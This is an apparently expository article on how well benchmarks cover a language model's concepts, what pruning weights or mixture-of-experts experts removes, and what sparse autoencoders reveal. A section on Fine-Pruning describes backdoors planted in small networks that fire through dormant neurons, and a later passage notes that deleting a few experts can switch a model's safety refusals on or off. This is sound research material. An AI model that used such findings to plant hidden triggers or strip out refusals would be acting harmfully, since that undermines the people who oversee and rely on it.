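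coverage of concept *c* in benchmark *b* = (total for *c* in *b*) ÷ (average total over all concepts in *b*)

For example, if a dictionary had only three concepts, with totals of 6, 2.9 and 0.1, the average would be 3 and their coverage would be 2, 0.97 and 0.03. A value of 1 means the benchmark activates the concept as much as it activates the average concept. Dividing by the average makes the figures comparable between benchmarks of different sizes.

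A suite's coverage of a concept is the mean of its benchmarks' coverage, with a zero for any benchmark that doesn't activate the concept. Bohacek and colleagues call a concept missing if this mean is below e^(−5), or about 0.007, so a missing concept may have been very slightly active. Among the rest, they call the lowest tenth underrepresented and the highest tenth overrepresented.

The method was applied to Llama 3.1 8B, with an autoencoder attached to layer 19 and a dictionary of more than 45,000 concepts. The suite contained ten benchmarks: four of reasoning, two of mathematics, two of factual accuracy and two of social bias. Most concepts had low coverage, but a few had extremely high coverage, including one for English Premier League football and one that marks the start of a new conversation.

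The suite missed 314 concepts, about 1% of the dictionary. Many of them concern the model's role as an assistant, such as explaining why it needs more information or what its limitations are. Others are legal, such as "Regulatory classification and compliance requirements". Nine of the ten benchmarks each missed at least 30% of the concepts, so the suite reached 99% only because they missed different concepts.

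Much of this is appropriate, since an arithmetic test doesn't need to cover football. Bohacek and colleagues therefore used another language model to identify the missing concepts that a benchmark ought to include. AGI Eval, which draws on exams written for people, was missing the concept "The need for thorough and objective assessment of evidence". In a separate analysis with the model Qwen3-4B, they found that compilation and computer security were among the least covered concepts in SWE-Bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software. None of its twelve software projects is a compiler or a security tool. Such a gap matters when testing for dangerous skills, because a model could be good at computer security without its SWE-Bench score reflecting it.

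The results are fairly stable. When Bohacek and colleagues repeated the Llama analysis 100 times, each time dropping a random fifth of the questions, the coverage scores barely changed. An autoencoder from a different model gave similar themes, though not the same individual concepts.

However, a concept missing from the benchmarks may still be common in everyday use. Chatbots often explain their limitations to users, so the parts of Llama involved are probably active in many conversations. They are inactive on these ten benchmarks, which consist mostly of questions with set answers. Ordinary conversations would be a good supplementary test for this kind of gap.

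The method also detects only concepts that the autoencoder has learned. An autoencoder is trained on a limited sample of text and has a limited dictionary, so it is most likely to leave out the rarest concepts, which then can't be among the 314 even if the benchmarks miss them. The 1% is a share of the dictionary at one layer of one model, and the benchmarks could miss a much larger share of Llama's abilities.

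Measures that use no data from inside the model have a similar blind spot. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) calculates coverage from the correlations between models' scores on different benchmarks. It finds that seven well-chosen benchmarks cover 90% of a larger collection, meaning that they capture most of the variation in its scores. An ability that no benchmark in the collection tests doesn't affect those scores, so it can't lower the coverage figure.

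### Active is not tested, and inactive is not able

Even a perfect record of which units a benchmark activates would not show which abilities it tests, for two reasons. First, a benchmark can activate a unit without testing what that unit does. A word problem about a chemist mixing two solutions may activate concepts from chemistry, but the answer requires only addition, so a model could get the same mark whether it knew a great deal of chemistry or almost none. Second, under superposition, a common feature may activate a neuron while a rare feature that shares the neuron is absent.

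Bohacek and colleagues make the same distinction under the heading "Concept Activation Is Not Capability". They estimate how well a model handles a concept by averaging its scores on the benchmark's questions, giving more weight to questions that activate the concept strongly. But a low average may only mean that the concept tends to come up in hard questions, and a high average may come from questions that mention the concept without depending on it.

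A test with 100% neuron coverage could still miss an ability that depends on a rare combination of neurons. Pei and colleagues give the example of a network that sorts pictures into faces and cars, with one neuron for noses and another for the colour red. Ordinary faces and red cars would cover both neurons, but the network might still mistake a clown with a red nose for a car, and only a test that included such a picture would reveal this. A layer with 1,000 neurons has 499,500 pairs, so a test can easily cover every neuron and leave most pairs untried.

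The other gap is that an inactive unit, such as a dead neuron, may not support any ability. A concept in the dictionary shows that the model represents something, but not that the model can use it. Llama 3.1 8B has a concept for regulatory compliance that the ten benchmarks barely exercised, but we would have to ask the model questions about regulations to find out whether it can answer them.

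## What is lost when seemingly unimportant weights are removed

Pruning sets some of a model's weights to zero, usually so that the model takes fewer resources to run. It might also show what the units that stay inactive during a benchmark do, because researchers can delete them, repeat the tests and see which abilities are gone. The result depends on how they define "inactive", and the simplest pruning method often removes weights that are in constant use.

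### Two ways to choose the weights

Magnitude pruning sets the weights with the smallest absolute values to zero, for example the smallest 30%. The usual argument for it is that multiplying an input by a weight near zero has almost no effect, which is true only if the input is not very large.

Wanda, the method that Sun and colleagues introduced, takes the inputs into account. It first runs a sample of text, the calibration data, through the model and records the value of every input on every token. The weight *W* that connects an input *X* to a neuron then gets this score:

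Wanda score = |*W*| × ‖*X*‖

The second term is the norm of the input, which is the square root of the sum of its squared values over all tokens. Within each neuron, Wanda deletes the weights with the lowest scores and leaves the others unchanged.

The two methods can disagree completely. Suppose the calibration data contains 10,000 tokens and a neuron has three inputs:

| Input | Value | Weight | Norm | Wanda score |
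|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 on every token | 0.1 | 100 | 10 |
| B | 20 on every token | 0.02 | 2,000 | 40 |
| C | 5 on one token, 0 on the rest | 0.8 | 5 | 4 |

Magnitude pruning deletes B's weight first because it is small, although B adds 0.4 to the neuron's sum on every token. Wanda deletes C's larger weight first because C is rarely active, although C adds 4 to the sum on the one token where it is active.

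Wanda comes closer to testing whether abilities sit in little-used parts, because it gives a weight a lower score when its input is rarely active. If an input is active on a share *p* of tokens, its norm is √*p* times that of an equally strong input that is always active. For an input active on one token in a million, the score is a thousand times lower. If the calibration data never activates the input, the score is zero however large the weight is. Sun and colleagues used 128 passages of web text, which could easily leave out a rare subject.

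The text used to score the weights affects which abilities survive. *Frustratingly Easy Task-aware Pruning for Large Language Models* (2025) adds information about particular tasks to Wanda's score and reports better average results than plain Wanda with 50%, 75% or 90% of the weights deleted.

### Half the weights, almost the same score

Sun and colleagues deleted half the weights in Llama 2 70B with the pruning method Wanda, and its average accuracy on seven tasks fell from 67.08% to 67.03%. Magnitude pruning reduced it to 60.93%. Smaller models lost more accuracy. The original 7B LLaMA fell from 59.99% to 54.21% with Wanda and to 46.94% with magnitude pruning.

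So removing about 35 billion weights from the larger model made almost no difference to its results on the seven tasks. Those weights might be redundant, or they might support abilities that the tasks don't measure.

Earlier work on a smaller model found that pruning harms some tasks much more than others. In *Compressing BERT*, Gordon, Duh and Andrews (2020) used magnitude pruning on BERT and then fine-tuned it on five language tasks. Deleting 30 to 40% of the weights did no harm. Deleting another 30% lowered accuracy by only one point on spotting duplicate questions, but by ten points on judging whether sentences are grammatical.

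Deleting a weight destroys the information in it, and holding it at zero also leaves the model with fewer weights to train. To separate these effects, Gordon and colleagues set weights to zero in some models but let fine-tuning change them again. With 40 to 60% of the weights deleted, these models did no better than models whose deleted weights stayed at zero, so lost information was the main problem. At 70% and above, having fewer weights to train began to matter as well.

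### The Junk DNA hypothesis

In *Junk DNA Hypothesis*, Yin, Jaiswal and colleagues (2023) argue that small weights contain knowledge that models need for difficult tasks. The name refers to the large part of the human genome that doesn't code for proteins, which looked useless until biologists found that some of it has important functions.

The basic experiment compares two ways of preparing a model for a task. Dense transfer fine-tunes the whole model. Sparse transfer first deletes the smallest weights, then fine-tunes the rest while holding the deleted ones at zero. The experiment used RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, and made the task harder by reducing the training data.

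For the other experiments, they pruned the chat model Vicuna and tested it without fine-tuning. They varied the difficulty in five ways:

- giving two, three or four options in multiple-choice questions;
- hiding the answer in a longer passage, or providing no passage at all;
- reducing the number of worked examples in the prompt from five to none;
- choosing tasks on which the model was further behind people;
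- asking for a fact outright instead of offering options.

In each case, pruning did more damage to the harder version. With five worked examples, Vicuna could lose up to 14% of its weights without a drop in performance, but with no examples it could not. The pattern also appeared with Wanda and with SparseGPT, another method that uses calibration data. It was much less clear with quantisation, which stores weights less precisely but doesn't delete them.

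Yin and colleagues added two more conditions to test whether fine-tuning could repair the damage. One kept the small weights but froze them during fine-tuning, and the other deleted them but let them grow back. Models that kept the original values did better than models that had lost them, even when the lost weights could grow back, so the original values contained something useful that fine-tuning didn't replace. On some easier tasks, freezing 90% of the weights made no difference.

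Yin and colleagues tried to repair this loss only with each task's own training data, a tiny amount compared with what the model originally learned from. More general training might restore more, so their evidence doesn't establish their claim that the loss is irreversible.

### Why harder tasks might fail first

Pruning could hurt difficult tasks more than easy ones even if it damaged everything equally and no weights were specific to the difficult tasks. Suppose it reduces a model's chance of getting any one step right from 99% to 97%. Success on one-step problems then falls by only two percentage points, but success on 20-step problems falls from 82% to 54%.

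Yin and colleagues' measure of loss also exaggerates the trend in the multiple-choice experiment, because it divides the drop in score by the original score without allowing for lucky guesses. Suppose a model knows half the answers before pruning and 40% afterwards, and guesses the rest. With two options, its score falls from 75% to 70%, a relative loss of 7%. With four options, the same loss of knowledge lowers its score from 62.5% to 55%, a relative loss of 12%.

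Guessing can't explain the results on tasks without options. The fine-tuning experiments are good evidence that small weights matter, but they don't show that the network rarely uses them. Much of what magnitude pruning deletes could resemble input B in the table above.

In *Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks*, Jankowski, Radicchi and colleagues (2025) found a similar relationship in much simpler networks. They trained networks with 64 hidden neurons to tell two kinds of image apart. As they deleted the smallest weights, accuracy fell much faster in networks trained on similar-looking images, such as the digits 7 and 9, than in networks trained on very different ones. The result suggests that a harder task needs more of a network's small weights, but because each network learned only one task, it can't show where a network with many abilities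 stores the hard ones.

Results from more recent language models are mixed. *Revisiting the Effectiveness of LLM Pruning for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) studies pruning in reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. In one comparison, GPT-4o graded a model's reasoning on AIME24, a set of difficult competition mathematics problems, before and after the pruning method Wanda removed 20% of the model's weights. The pruned model scored slightly higher, 2.63 against 2.50 with a limit of 2,048 tokens and 2.30 against 2.23 with a limit of 8,192. This is evidence against the idea that pruning always harms hard tasks first, but the scores measure the quality of the reasoning, so the pruned model may still have got fewer answers right.

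*Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that a pruned model's performance can depend heavily on which weights are removed. Its method switches off attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, and measures the effect. This is meant to protect heads that are numerically small but critical. In one test, a model with 20% of its weights removed scored 70.8% on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, with this method and 43.9% with Wanda, another pruning method. Wanda did better on some other combinations of model and benchmark.

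### Do rare features survive pruning?

*How Pruning Reshapes Features* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) reports that rarely active features survive pruning better than common ones. This is the opposite of what one might expect if pruning destroyed specialised knowledge first. The study applied both magnitude pruning and Wanda to three small language models (Gemma 3 1B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B).

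The researchers trained one sparse autoencoder on the activations of each original model and another on those of each pruned version. They then compared the directions of the features the two autoencoders had learned, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. A feature counted as surviving if it and a feature from the other autoencoder were each other's closest match, with a similarity of at least 0.7.

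Borobia and colleagues divided the features into five equal groups by firing rate. In 11 of the 17 conditions they compared, survival fell with every step from the rarest group to the most common. The results for Gemma 3 1B include the largest gaps:

| Pruning of Gemma 3 1B | Perplexity | Rarest fifth surviving | Most common fifth surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | | |
| Magnitude, 30% | 333 | 76.0% | 14.6% |
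| Wanda, 30% | 822 | 85.2% | 35.1% |
| Magnitude, 50% | over 1 million | 22.5% | 0.1% |
| Wanda, 50% | 34,020 | 65.2% | 0.6% |

These findings suggest that common features depend on heavily shared weights, while rare features depend on weights that overlap less. This is hard to reconcile with superposition, in which rare features can share dimensions most easily.

A feature's survival doesn't mean that an ability is still there, since survival here is a geometric similarity between two dictionaries. The perplexity column gives roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. After Wanda deleted half its weights, Gemma 3 1B could barely predict text, yet almost two thirds of its rarest features still counted as surviving. With 30% of the weights deleted, more features survived with Wanda than with magnitude pruning, but perplexity was worse.

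Damage to the model doesn't explain the whole pattern, though. In Llama 3.2 1B, deleting 30% of the weights with Wanda raised perplexity only from 17.7 to 20.9. After that deletion, 95.7% of the rarest features survived, compared with 56.5% of the most common.

Borobia and colleagues also checked whether surviving features matter more to the model's output. They deleted the 100 best-matched and the 100 worst-matched features, one at a time, and measured how much the model's predictions changed. The average effects of the two groups differed by at most 1.2%.

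This test may have been too crude to find a difference. It deleted a feature by replacing the model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction of them, minus that feature. For the unpruned Gemma 3 1B, the reconstruction missed about 37% of the variation in the activations, so using it would change the predictions even with no feature deleted. That change is the same for both groups and could have hidden the effect of individual features.

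### The problem of a shared starting point

An autoencoder's features start as random directions set by a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) changed only the seed and found that two autoencoders for Llama 3 8B shared just 30% of their features. When Borobia and colleagues trained autoencoders on the same model with different seeds, only 1.1 to 3.9% of features matched.

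By contrast, 50 to 80% of features matched between original and lightly pruned models. Borobia and colleagues take this large gap as evidence that they are measuring a real effect of pruning. But a pruned model is unlikely to resemble the original more closely than the original resembles itself. They say they used seed 0 as the reference for these comparisons, so the most likely explanation is that both autoencoders started from the same random directions.

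In that case, a feature that training barely changed would match simply because it stayed near its starting point. Rare features are the most likely to do this, since training this type of autoencoder updates a feature only on tokens where it is active. A feature can match even without staying very close to its starting point. If it keeps a similarity of 0.84 to its starting direction in both autoencoders and otherwise drifts in unrelated directions, the two versions will have a similarity of about 0.84 × 0.84 = 0.71, just enough to count as survival.

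Independent evidence suggests that features can stay near their starting points. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained an autoencoder on a language model. After 5% of training, most feature directions had barely moved, but the autoencoder already explained 80% of the variation in the activations, compared with 86% at the end. Paulo and Belrose suspect that a shared seed also explains why an earlier study succeeded in matching features between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2.

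Rare features tend to match less well than common ones across autoencoders trained with different seeds. The least active features that Paulo and Belrose examined had no match in any of eight other autoencoders, although the relationship wasn't consistent across all firing rates. For *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2. Features that almost never reappeared were active on an average of 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for those that almost always reappeared. Removing the unstable features harmed the model's predictions much less than removing the stable ones, even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features to compensate for their lower firing rate.

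The shared seed therefore probably accounts for at least part of the survival advantage of rare features. The rare features may still represent something real that each autoencoder divides up differently. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features, taken together, covered much the same region of activation space in every autoencoder.

Autoencoders may also miss most of a model's rare features. Korznikov and colleagues tested this with artificial activations made from 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others. Three of the four types of autoencoder recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, and the best recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent, so autoencoders provide little information about how pruning affects the rarest ones.

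To avoid the seed problem, one can train an autoencoder on the original model and use it unchanged on the pruned one. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) reports that this works with only a slight loss of performance. In *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026) used fixed autoencoders on four models and found that magnitude pruning generally did more damage than Wanda or SparseGPT.

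Gupte and colleagues also found that this damage may not show up in overall scores. In the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B, deleting the smallest half of the weights by magnitude reduced a measure of how well the autoencoder preserves the model's predictions only from 0.989 to 0.964. But another score, which measures whether deleting the features for one concept affects only that concept, fell from 0.042 to 0.009.

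They didn't separate rare features from common ones, so their results don't show whether rare features survive. A better test would use a fixed autoencoder to compare how strongly each feature responds to the same text before and after pruning. Another test would repeat Borobia and colleagues' experiment with a different seed for the pruned model.

### A planted response in dormant neurons

Backdoors that researchers deliberately put into networks are the clearest case of a behaviour in otherwise silent neurons. A backdoor is a hidden response that a network gives only when its input contains a particular trigger. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) recreated three backdoors in networks that all did well on ordinary tests: a face-recognition network that identified anyone wearing certain sunglasses as one particular person, a speech-recognition network that misidentified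 digits when it detected a certain noise, and a traffic-sign network that misclassified signs with a sticky note on them.

In the face and speech networks, the trigger activated neurons that were dormant on ordinary inputs, as earlier researchers had already found for the traffic signs. Liu and colleagues therefore ran ordinary inputs through each network and deleted neurons from one late layer, starting with those that had the lowest average activation. They describe three rough phases:

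1. The first neurons they deleted responded to neither ordinary inputs nor the trigger, so nothing changed.
2. The next ones responded to the trigger but not to ordinary inputs, so the planted response became less reliable while ordinary accuracy held up.
3. The last ones responded to ordinary inputs, so accuracy began to fall.

Neurons were deleted until ordinary accuracy had dropped by about 4%, which reduced the success rate of the planted response from 99% to 0% in the face network, from 77% to 13% in the speech network and from 98% to 35% in the traffic-sign network. The response collapsed only after 68% to 82% of the neurons in the layer had been deleted, so these layers had a great deal of spare capacity.

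The localisation and coverage claims both hold for the face network, because ordinary tests didn't activate the neurons behind the response, and deleting those neurons removed it without much other harm. But these were small networks with ReLU neurons, and the planted behaviour was a simple wrong answer, far less complex than an ability such as writing software. Later planted behaviours were harder to separate from normal ones, partly because training can put both in the same neurons.

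### What pruning can reveal about location

If a model can still do a task after pruning, it didn't need the deleted weights for that task. A failure is much harder to interpret, because the deleted weights may have stored the ability, switched it on, or supported some general skill the task requires. Magnitude pruning also deletes weights throughout the network, so even a clear loss wouldn't show which part of the network mattered. Deleting whole neurons, or whole experts in a mixture-of-experts model, ties a loss to a more specific part.

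Showing that an ability is localised requires evidence that equally difficult abilities survive the deletion, not just easier ones, since a fragile ability may fail after any kind of damage. The Junk DNA experiments don't compare equally difficult tasks, so they can't show whether the deleted weights were specialised or the deletion caused general damage.

To test little-used parts specifically, researchers would have to select weights whose inputs are rarely active and compare them with weights of similar size whose inputs are often active. Magnitude and the Wanda score don't separate these two groups, because both can give the same score to a weight the network uses constantly and one it almost never uses.

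Pruning can also improve performance on a task if it removes weights that were suppressing an ability, as it might in a model fine-tuned to hide one. So a model that gains an ability after pruning may already have had it in frequently active parts of the network.

Pruning reveals the loss of an ability only if somebody tests for it. Liu and colleagues had the triggers, so they could watch the planted responses disappear. They point out that a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't tell how many neurons to delete.

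## What the experts in mixture-of-experts models hold

Mixture-of-experts models are a natural place to look for an ability stored in a rarely used part of a network, because researchers can delete a whole expert and the router's choices show which experts each token used. How much deleting an expert reveals depends on whether it holds one kind of ability or several unrelated ones, and on what the rest of the layer does without it.

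### How a layer chooses its experts

A mixture-of-experts layer handles each token in four steps:

1. The router multiplies the token's list of numbers by a separate row of weights for each expert, which gives every expert a score.
2. It turns the scores into probabilities, usually with a function called softmax. An expert with score *s* gets the probability e^*s* divided by the sum of the same quantity over all experts, so the probabilities add up to 1.
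3. It selects the *k* experts with the highest probabilities, and only these process the token.
4. The layer multiplies each selected expert's output by that expert's probability and adds up the results.

Suppose a layer has four experts with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the router selects the first two. The layer's output is 0.4 times the output of expert 1 plus 0.3 times the output of expert 2. Some models first rescale the two probabilities to add up to 1, which gives 0.57 and 0.43. Whether a model does this matters when somebody deletes an expert.

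Some models also have shared experts, which process every token regardless of the router. Each mixture-of-experts layer in DeepSeek-V2-Lite has two shared experts and 64 ordinary ones, and the router selects six of the ordinary experts for each token. The shared experts are meant to handle what all text has in common, which should let the others specialise.

Without some correction during training, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts and leave the rest undertrained. Developers therefore usually add a load-balancing loss, a penalty for uneven use. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, give a standard version:

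penalty = α × *N* × (sum of *f* × *P* over all experts)

Here *N* is the number of experts, *f* is the share of a batch's tokens that go to an expert, *P* is the average probability the router gives that expert, and α is a small constant such as 0.01. Suppose there are four experts and the router selects one per token. If use is perfectly even, *f* and *P* are both a quarter for every expert and the penalty is α. If every token goes to the same expert with a probability of 1, the penalty is 4α.

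The load-balancing loss makes it unlikely that a whole expert will go almost unused throughout training. But it only evens out use over a batch of mixed text, so an expert can process its fair share of the training data and still go unused on a particular subject or benchmark.

### More than a trillion combinations

Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts per layer and selects eight for each token, so each layer has about 1.4 trillion possible sets of experts. A benchmark of 200,000 tokens can use at most 200,000 of these sets in each layer, or about one in seven million. Ying and colleagues found that benchmarks typically use more than 90% of the experts, but even a benchmark that used every expert would miss almost all of the possible sets.

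A new set of experts does not by itself imply that the model has hidden skills, because no weights belong to a particular set. Each expert does the same calculation on a token whichever other experts the router selects, and the layer only adds up the results. A new set therefore only combines outputs that the model has already used in other sums. The model also has little opportunity to learn anything specific to one set during training, since each set would come up only about ten times if a run of 14 trillion tokens used them all equally.

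A later layer could respond to one particular sum of expert outputs, so a rare set of experts might trigger a rare circuit. Rare combinations of neurons could do the same in a network without experts. Because there are so many possible combinations of experts, the fact that every expert was active isn't evidence that a test was thorough. But a tester needs some other reason to expect a skill in the untested combinations.

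### One subject per expert, or many unrelated features

*RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) distinguishes two accounts of how experts specialise. Text contains far more fine-grained topics and constructions than a layer has experts, so each expert must handle many of them. On the domain account, an expert handles similar topics, which might be anatomy, diseases and medical procedures. On the superposed account, an expert handles unrelated topics, much as a neuron helps represent unrelated features under superposition.

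Hidden abilities would be much easier to find if the domain account were right. An expert for virology would be nearly idle during an arithmetic benchmark, and deleting it would remove the model's knowledge of virology and little else. On the superposed account, the same expert might also handle cookery and legal citations, so many ordinary tests would activate it, and deleting it would somewhat weaken the model in several unrelated subjects.

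Lasy and colleagues give two theoretical reasons to expect superposed experts. Topics that rarely occur together can share an expert without interfering, just as rare features can share neurons. Load balancing may also lead to superposed experts. If a batch of training text covers only a few subjects, the router can spread its tokens evenly only by sending text on the same subject to many different experts. This second argument depends on small batches, but OLMoE, one of the two models they studied, was trained on batches of 4 million tokens. A batch that size holds about 1,000 passages of 4,000 tokens, which should cover many subjects, so the argument probably applies to OLMoE only if the developers balanced the load over smaller portions of each batch.

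To see which account fits real models, the researchers used sparse autoencoder features as stand-ins for topics. For each expert in a layer, they estimated how much deleting each feature would affect whether the router selects that expert, and kept the 20 features with the largest effects. No feature could be assigned to more than one expert. They generated a short description of each feature from the text that activates it most, and grouped the descriptions by meaning into about 50 clusters.

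If an expert had a single subject, all 20 of its features should fall into one cluster, while 20 features chosen at random would fall into about 16.6 on average. In the deepest layers tested, an expert's features fell into an average of 11.3 clusters in gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, and 10.8 in OLMoE. One expert responded to both "C/C++ preprocessor directives" and "spices and herbs", and another to both medical conditions and electronic components.

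Requiring a single cluster is a strict test of the domain account, since an expert in medicine could easily have features in separate clusters for anatomy, drugs and hospitals. But the figure of 16.6 assumes clusters of equal size. Unequal clusters would lower it, so the experts may be closer to a random mixture than they appear. The result is good evidence against each expert having one narrow subject, but experts could still have loose themes.

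Much of the routing also remains unexplained. Lasy and colleagues combined the features into a description of each expert and had a language model predict from it whether the expert would be active on new text. The predictions scored 0.49 for gpt-oss-20b and 0.60 for OLMoE, where 1 is perfect and always answering "active" would score 0.26. Predictions from simple lists of the tokens most often sent to each expert scored 0.30 and 0.34. So the features are more informative than the tokens alone, but an expert could still have roles that its description leaves out.

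Some findings seem to favour the domain account. Certain multilingual models have experts that are active mostly on particular languages, and deleting a small set of experts can reliably switch a model's safety refusals on or off. Lasy and colleagues reply that such results show only that an expert takes part in a language or behaviour, not that it does nothing else. An expert that is often active on Spanish may be active mostly on other text. This is a fair reply, but the localisation claim doesn't require an expert to have only one role. Testing that claim requires deleting experts and measuring many abilities.

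### Cleaner features inside an expert

Even if an expert handles unrelated topics, it may store them separately. Chaudhari and colleagues studied this by adding experts to Elhage and colleagues' toy models of superposition. With the same total number of weights, models with more experts had less superposition. Features that go to different experts can't interfere with each other, so each expert has fewer features to keep apart.

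They also compared which features an expert stores cleanly, meaning with little interference, with how often the router uses that expert. They trained 100 models with ten experts each, so an even share of use would be 10%. With ordinary random starting weights, the results were:

| Features stored cleanly | Number of experts | Average use | Use when those features are present | Use when only those features are present |
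|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 461 | | | |
| 1 | 387 | 9.6% | 17.9% | 67.2% |
| 2 | 138 | 9.6% | 30.3% | 95.7% |
| 3 | 13 | 8.4% | 40.2% | 100% |
| 4 | 1 | 1.4% | 14.7% | 100% |

An expert that stores a feature cleanly therefore tends to be the one the router selects when that feature appears. The expert in the last row comes closest to a little-used specialist. It handled only 1.4% of all inputs, but these included every input that contained only its own features. But it was one expert in a thousand, and nearly half of the experts stored no feature cleanly.

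These results are compatible with the superposed account, because an expert can store C++ and spices separately even if the router sends it text about both. If the same is true of language models, a rare ability might have its own direction inside one expert, and deleting the whole expert would be too crude a way to find it. Chaudhari and colleagues used artificial features that were independent of each other, and they caution that the results may not carry over to large language models.

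### The standing committee

Some experts seem to be active regardless of the subject. In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for such experts in OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B. They used MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 academic and professional subjects, and grouped the subjects into nine domains, such as mathematics, humanities, and business and law. For each domain, they averaged the router's probability for each expert and listed the *k* experts with the highest averages, where *k* is the number of experts the model normally selects.

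The lists were very similar across domains. Their average overlap (the number of experts on both lists divided by the number on at least one) was about 0.87 in all three models. Two lists of eight experts would have an overlap of 0.78 if they shared seven experts and 1 if they shared all eight.

Wang and colleagues took the experts that made the list in more than 80% of domains, chose those with the best combination of high and stable rank, and called them the standing committee. In the layers they describe in detail, the committee had two to five members and received between 29.7% and 70.5% of the total routing weight. In one layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, five of the 128 experts received 67% of the weight, although an even share for five experts would be about 4%. DeepSeek-V2-Lite also had a standing committee, despite its shared experts.

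The committee's experts responded consistently to words such as "the", "which" and "suppose". Technical terms went to many other experts, depending on context. This suggests that specialised knowledge is mostly outside the committee, spread over many experts rather than held in one that a researcher could remove.

Wang and colleagues found that a few experts held most of the weight even though training used a load-balancing loss. This may be because they normally recorded the router's probabilities only at the last token of each question. Multiple-choice prompts often end in the same way, such as with "Answer:". An expert that specialises in such endings would look dominant in every domain, even if it processed only its fair share of all tokens. The experts that handled words specific to chemistry or law could differ a great deal without affecting the measurement.

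Wang and colleagues also suppressed the committee in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite at a time. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 39% to 12% for an early layer, 9% for a middle layer and 3% for a late one, and the model gave no answer to more than a third of the questions. They did not compare this with suppressing other experts, such as a random group or an equally active one. They also rescaled the remaining experts' probabilities to add up to 1. If a committee receives 60% of the routing weight, this multiplies every other expert's output by 2.5, which could itself do a lot of damage.

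### Removing experts as a test of location

Expert pruning is the most direct test of whether an ability sits in particular experts. Most methods score each expert on a calibration text and delete the lowest-scoring ones, as Wanda does with weights. These are usually the experts that the text seldom uses. If abilities sit in separate experts, the choice of calibration text should determine which abilities survive.

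For arithmetic, it does. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OMP-MoE*, build up the set of experts to keep one at a time, each time adding the one that brings the layer's output closest to the original. When they used this method to delete half the experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B, its score on GSM8K, the benchmark of school arithmetic problems, depended heavily on the text:

| Qwen3-30B-A3B | GSM8K |
|---|---|
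| Full model | 89.1% |
| Half the experts deleted, calibrated on maths | 89.8% |
| Half the experts deleted, calibrated on Wikipedia articles | 53.1% |

Two other pruning methods scored 89.5% and 88.8% using the same maths text, so the result doesn't depend on the details of Li and colleagues' method. Half the experts are enough for school arithmetic, but not the half that best preserves the model's behaviour on Wikipedia articles.

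It would be tempting to conclude that the model has a set of experts for maths. In that case, a model that kept its maths experts at the expense of others should do worse at other subjects. Ali, Bibi and colleagues (2026), in *What We Keep of What We Forget*, provide a comparison of this kind for OLMoE. They deleted half its experts, calibrating either on general text or on the training problems of GSM8K, and tested the results on GSM8K and on nine multiple-choice benchmarks:

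| OLMoE | GSM8K | Nine multiple-choice benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 45.5% | 66.8% |
| Half deleted, calibrated on general text | 0.7% | 51.5% |
| Half deleted, calibrated on GSM8K problems | 44.3% | 54.0% |

The model calibrated on arithmetic kept nearly all of its arithmetic ability and did slightly better overall on the other benchmarks, gaining on MMLU but losing on common-sense questions. The experts that matter for arithmetic therefore seem to be useful for many other tasks too, which fits the superposed account better than the domain account.

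In OLMoE, 65% of the experts deleted with one calibration text were also deleted with the other. The overlap would be 50% by chance, and it was 94% between two samples of general text. Changing the subject of the calibration text therefore changed roughly a third of the deleted experts, and the GSM8K score went from almost zero to almost normal.

### What a general calibration text leaves out

Deleting experts based on calibration with general text can damage abilities that such text seldom requires, and standard tests may not reveal the damage. Ali and colleagues calibrated on Zyda-2, a large general dataset for training language models, and deleted a quarter of the experts in three models. The models kept 92 to 97% of their accuracy on multiple-choice benchmarks, but only 5 to 65% of their scores on GSM8K and 0 to 17% on programming problems.

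When Ali and colleagues calibrated on GSM8K problems instead, all three models kept essentially all of their arithmetic ability with a quarter of the experts deleted. Having fewer experts therefore did not make the loss inevitable. Anyone who had tested the first set of models only with multiple-choice questions would have concluded that the deleted experts did very little.

Small changes in the calibration text can also greatly affect multiple-choice scores. Ali and colleagues deleted half of DeepSeek-V2-Lite's experts twice, calibrating once on Zyda-2 and once on C4, a large collection of web pages. Both are general text, and 86.2% of the deleted experts were the same. MMLU accuracy was 40.98% with Zyda-2 and 22.95% with C4, which is no better than guessing among four options.

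Each version lacked 832 experts, and the two differed in only about 115 of those deletions, or four or five per layer. Those experts might contain much of the knowledge that MMLU requires. However, the method also replaced each deleted expert with a constant, its average output on the calibration text, so the replacements differed between the two versions too.

A score at the level of guessing doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone, either. After Ali and colleagues deleted half the experts in another model, Moonlight, it answered "A" to 93% of MMLU questions. With a better replacement for the deleted experts, its accuracy was 28.7%, and correcting for its preference for certain letters raised that to 37.7%, so this bias had been hiding some of the model's remaining knowledge.

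### A case where the calibration text mattered less

Salim, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning*, found that gpt-oss-20b was much less sensitive to the calibration text. They could delete about half of its experts before it performed worse than the full model. More calibration text didn't consistently help. With moderate pruning, calibrating on English text alone preserved performance in seven languages, but this worked less well when they deleted more experts.

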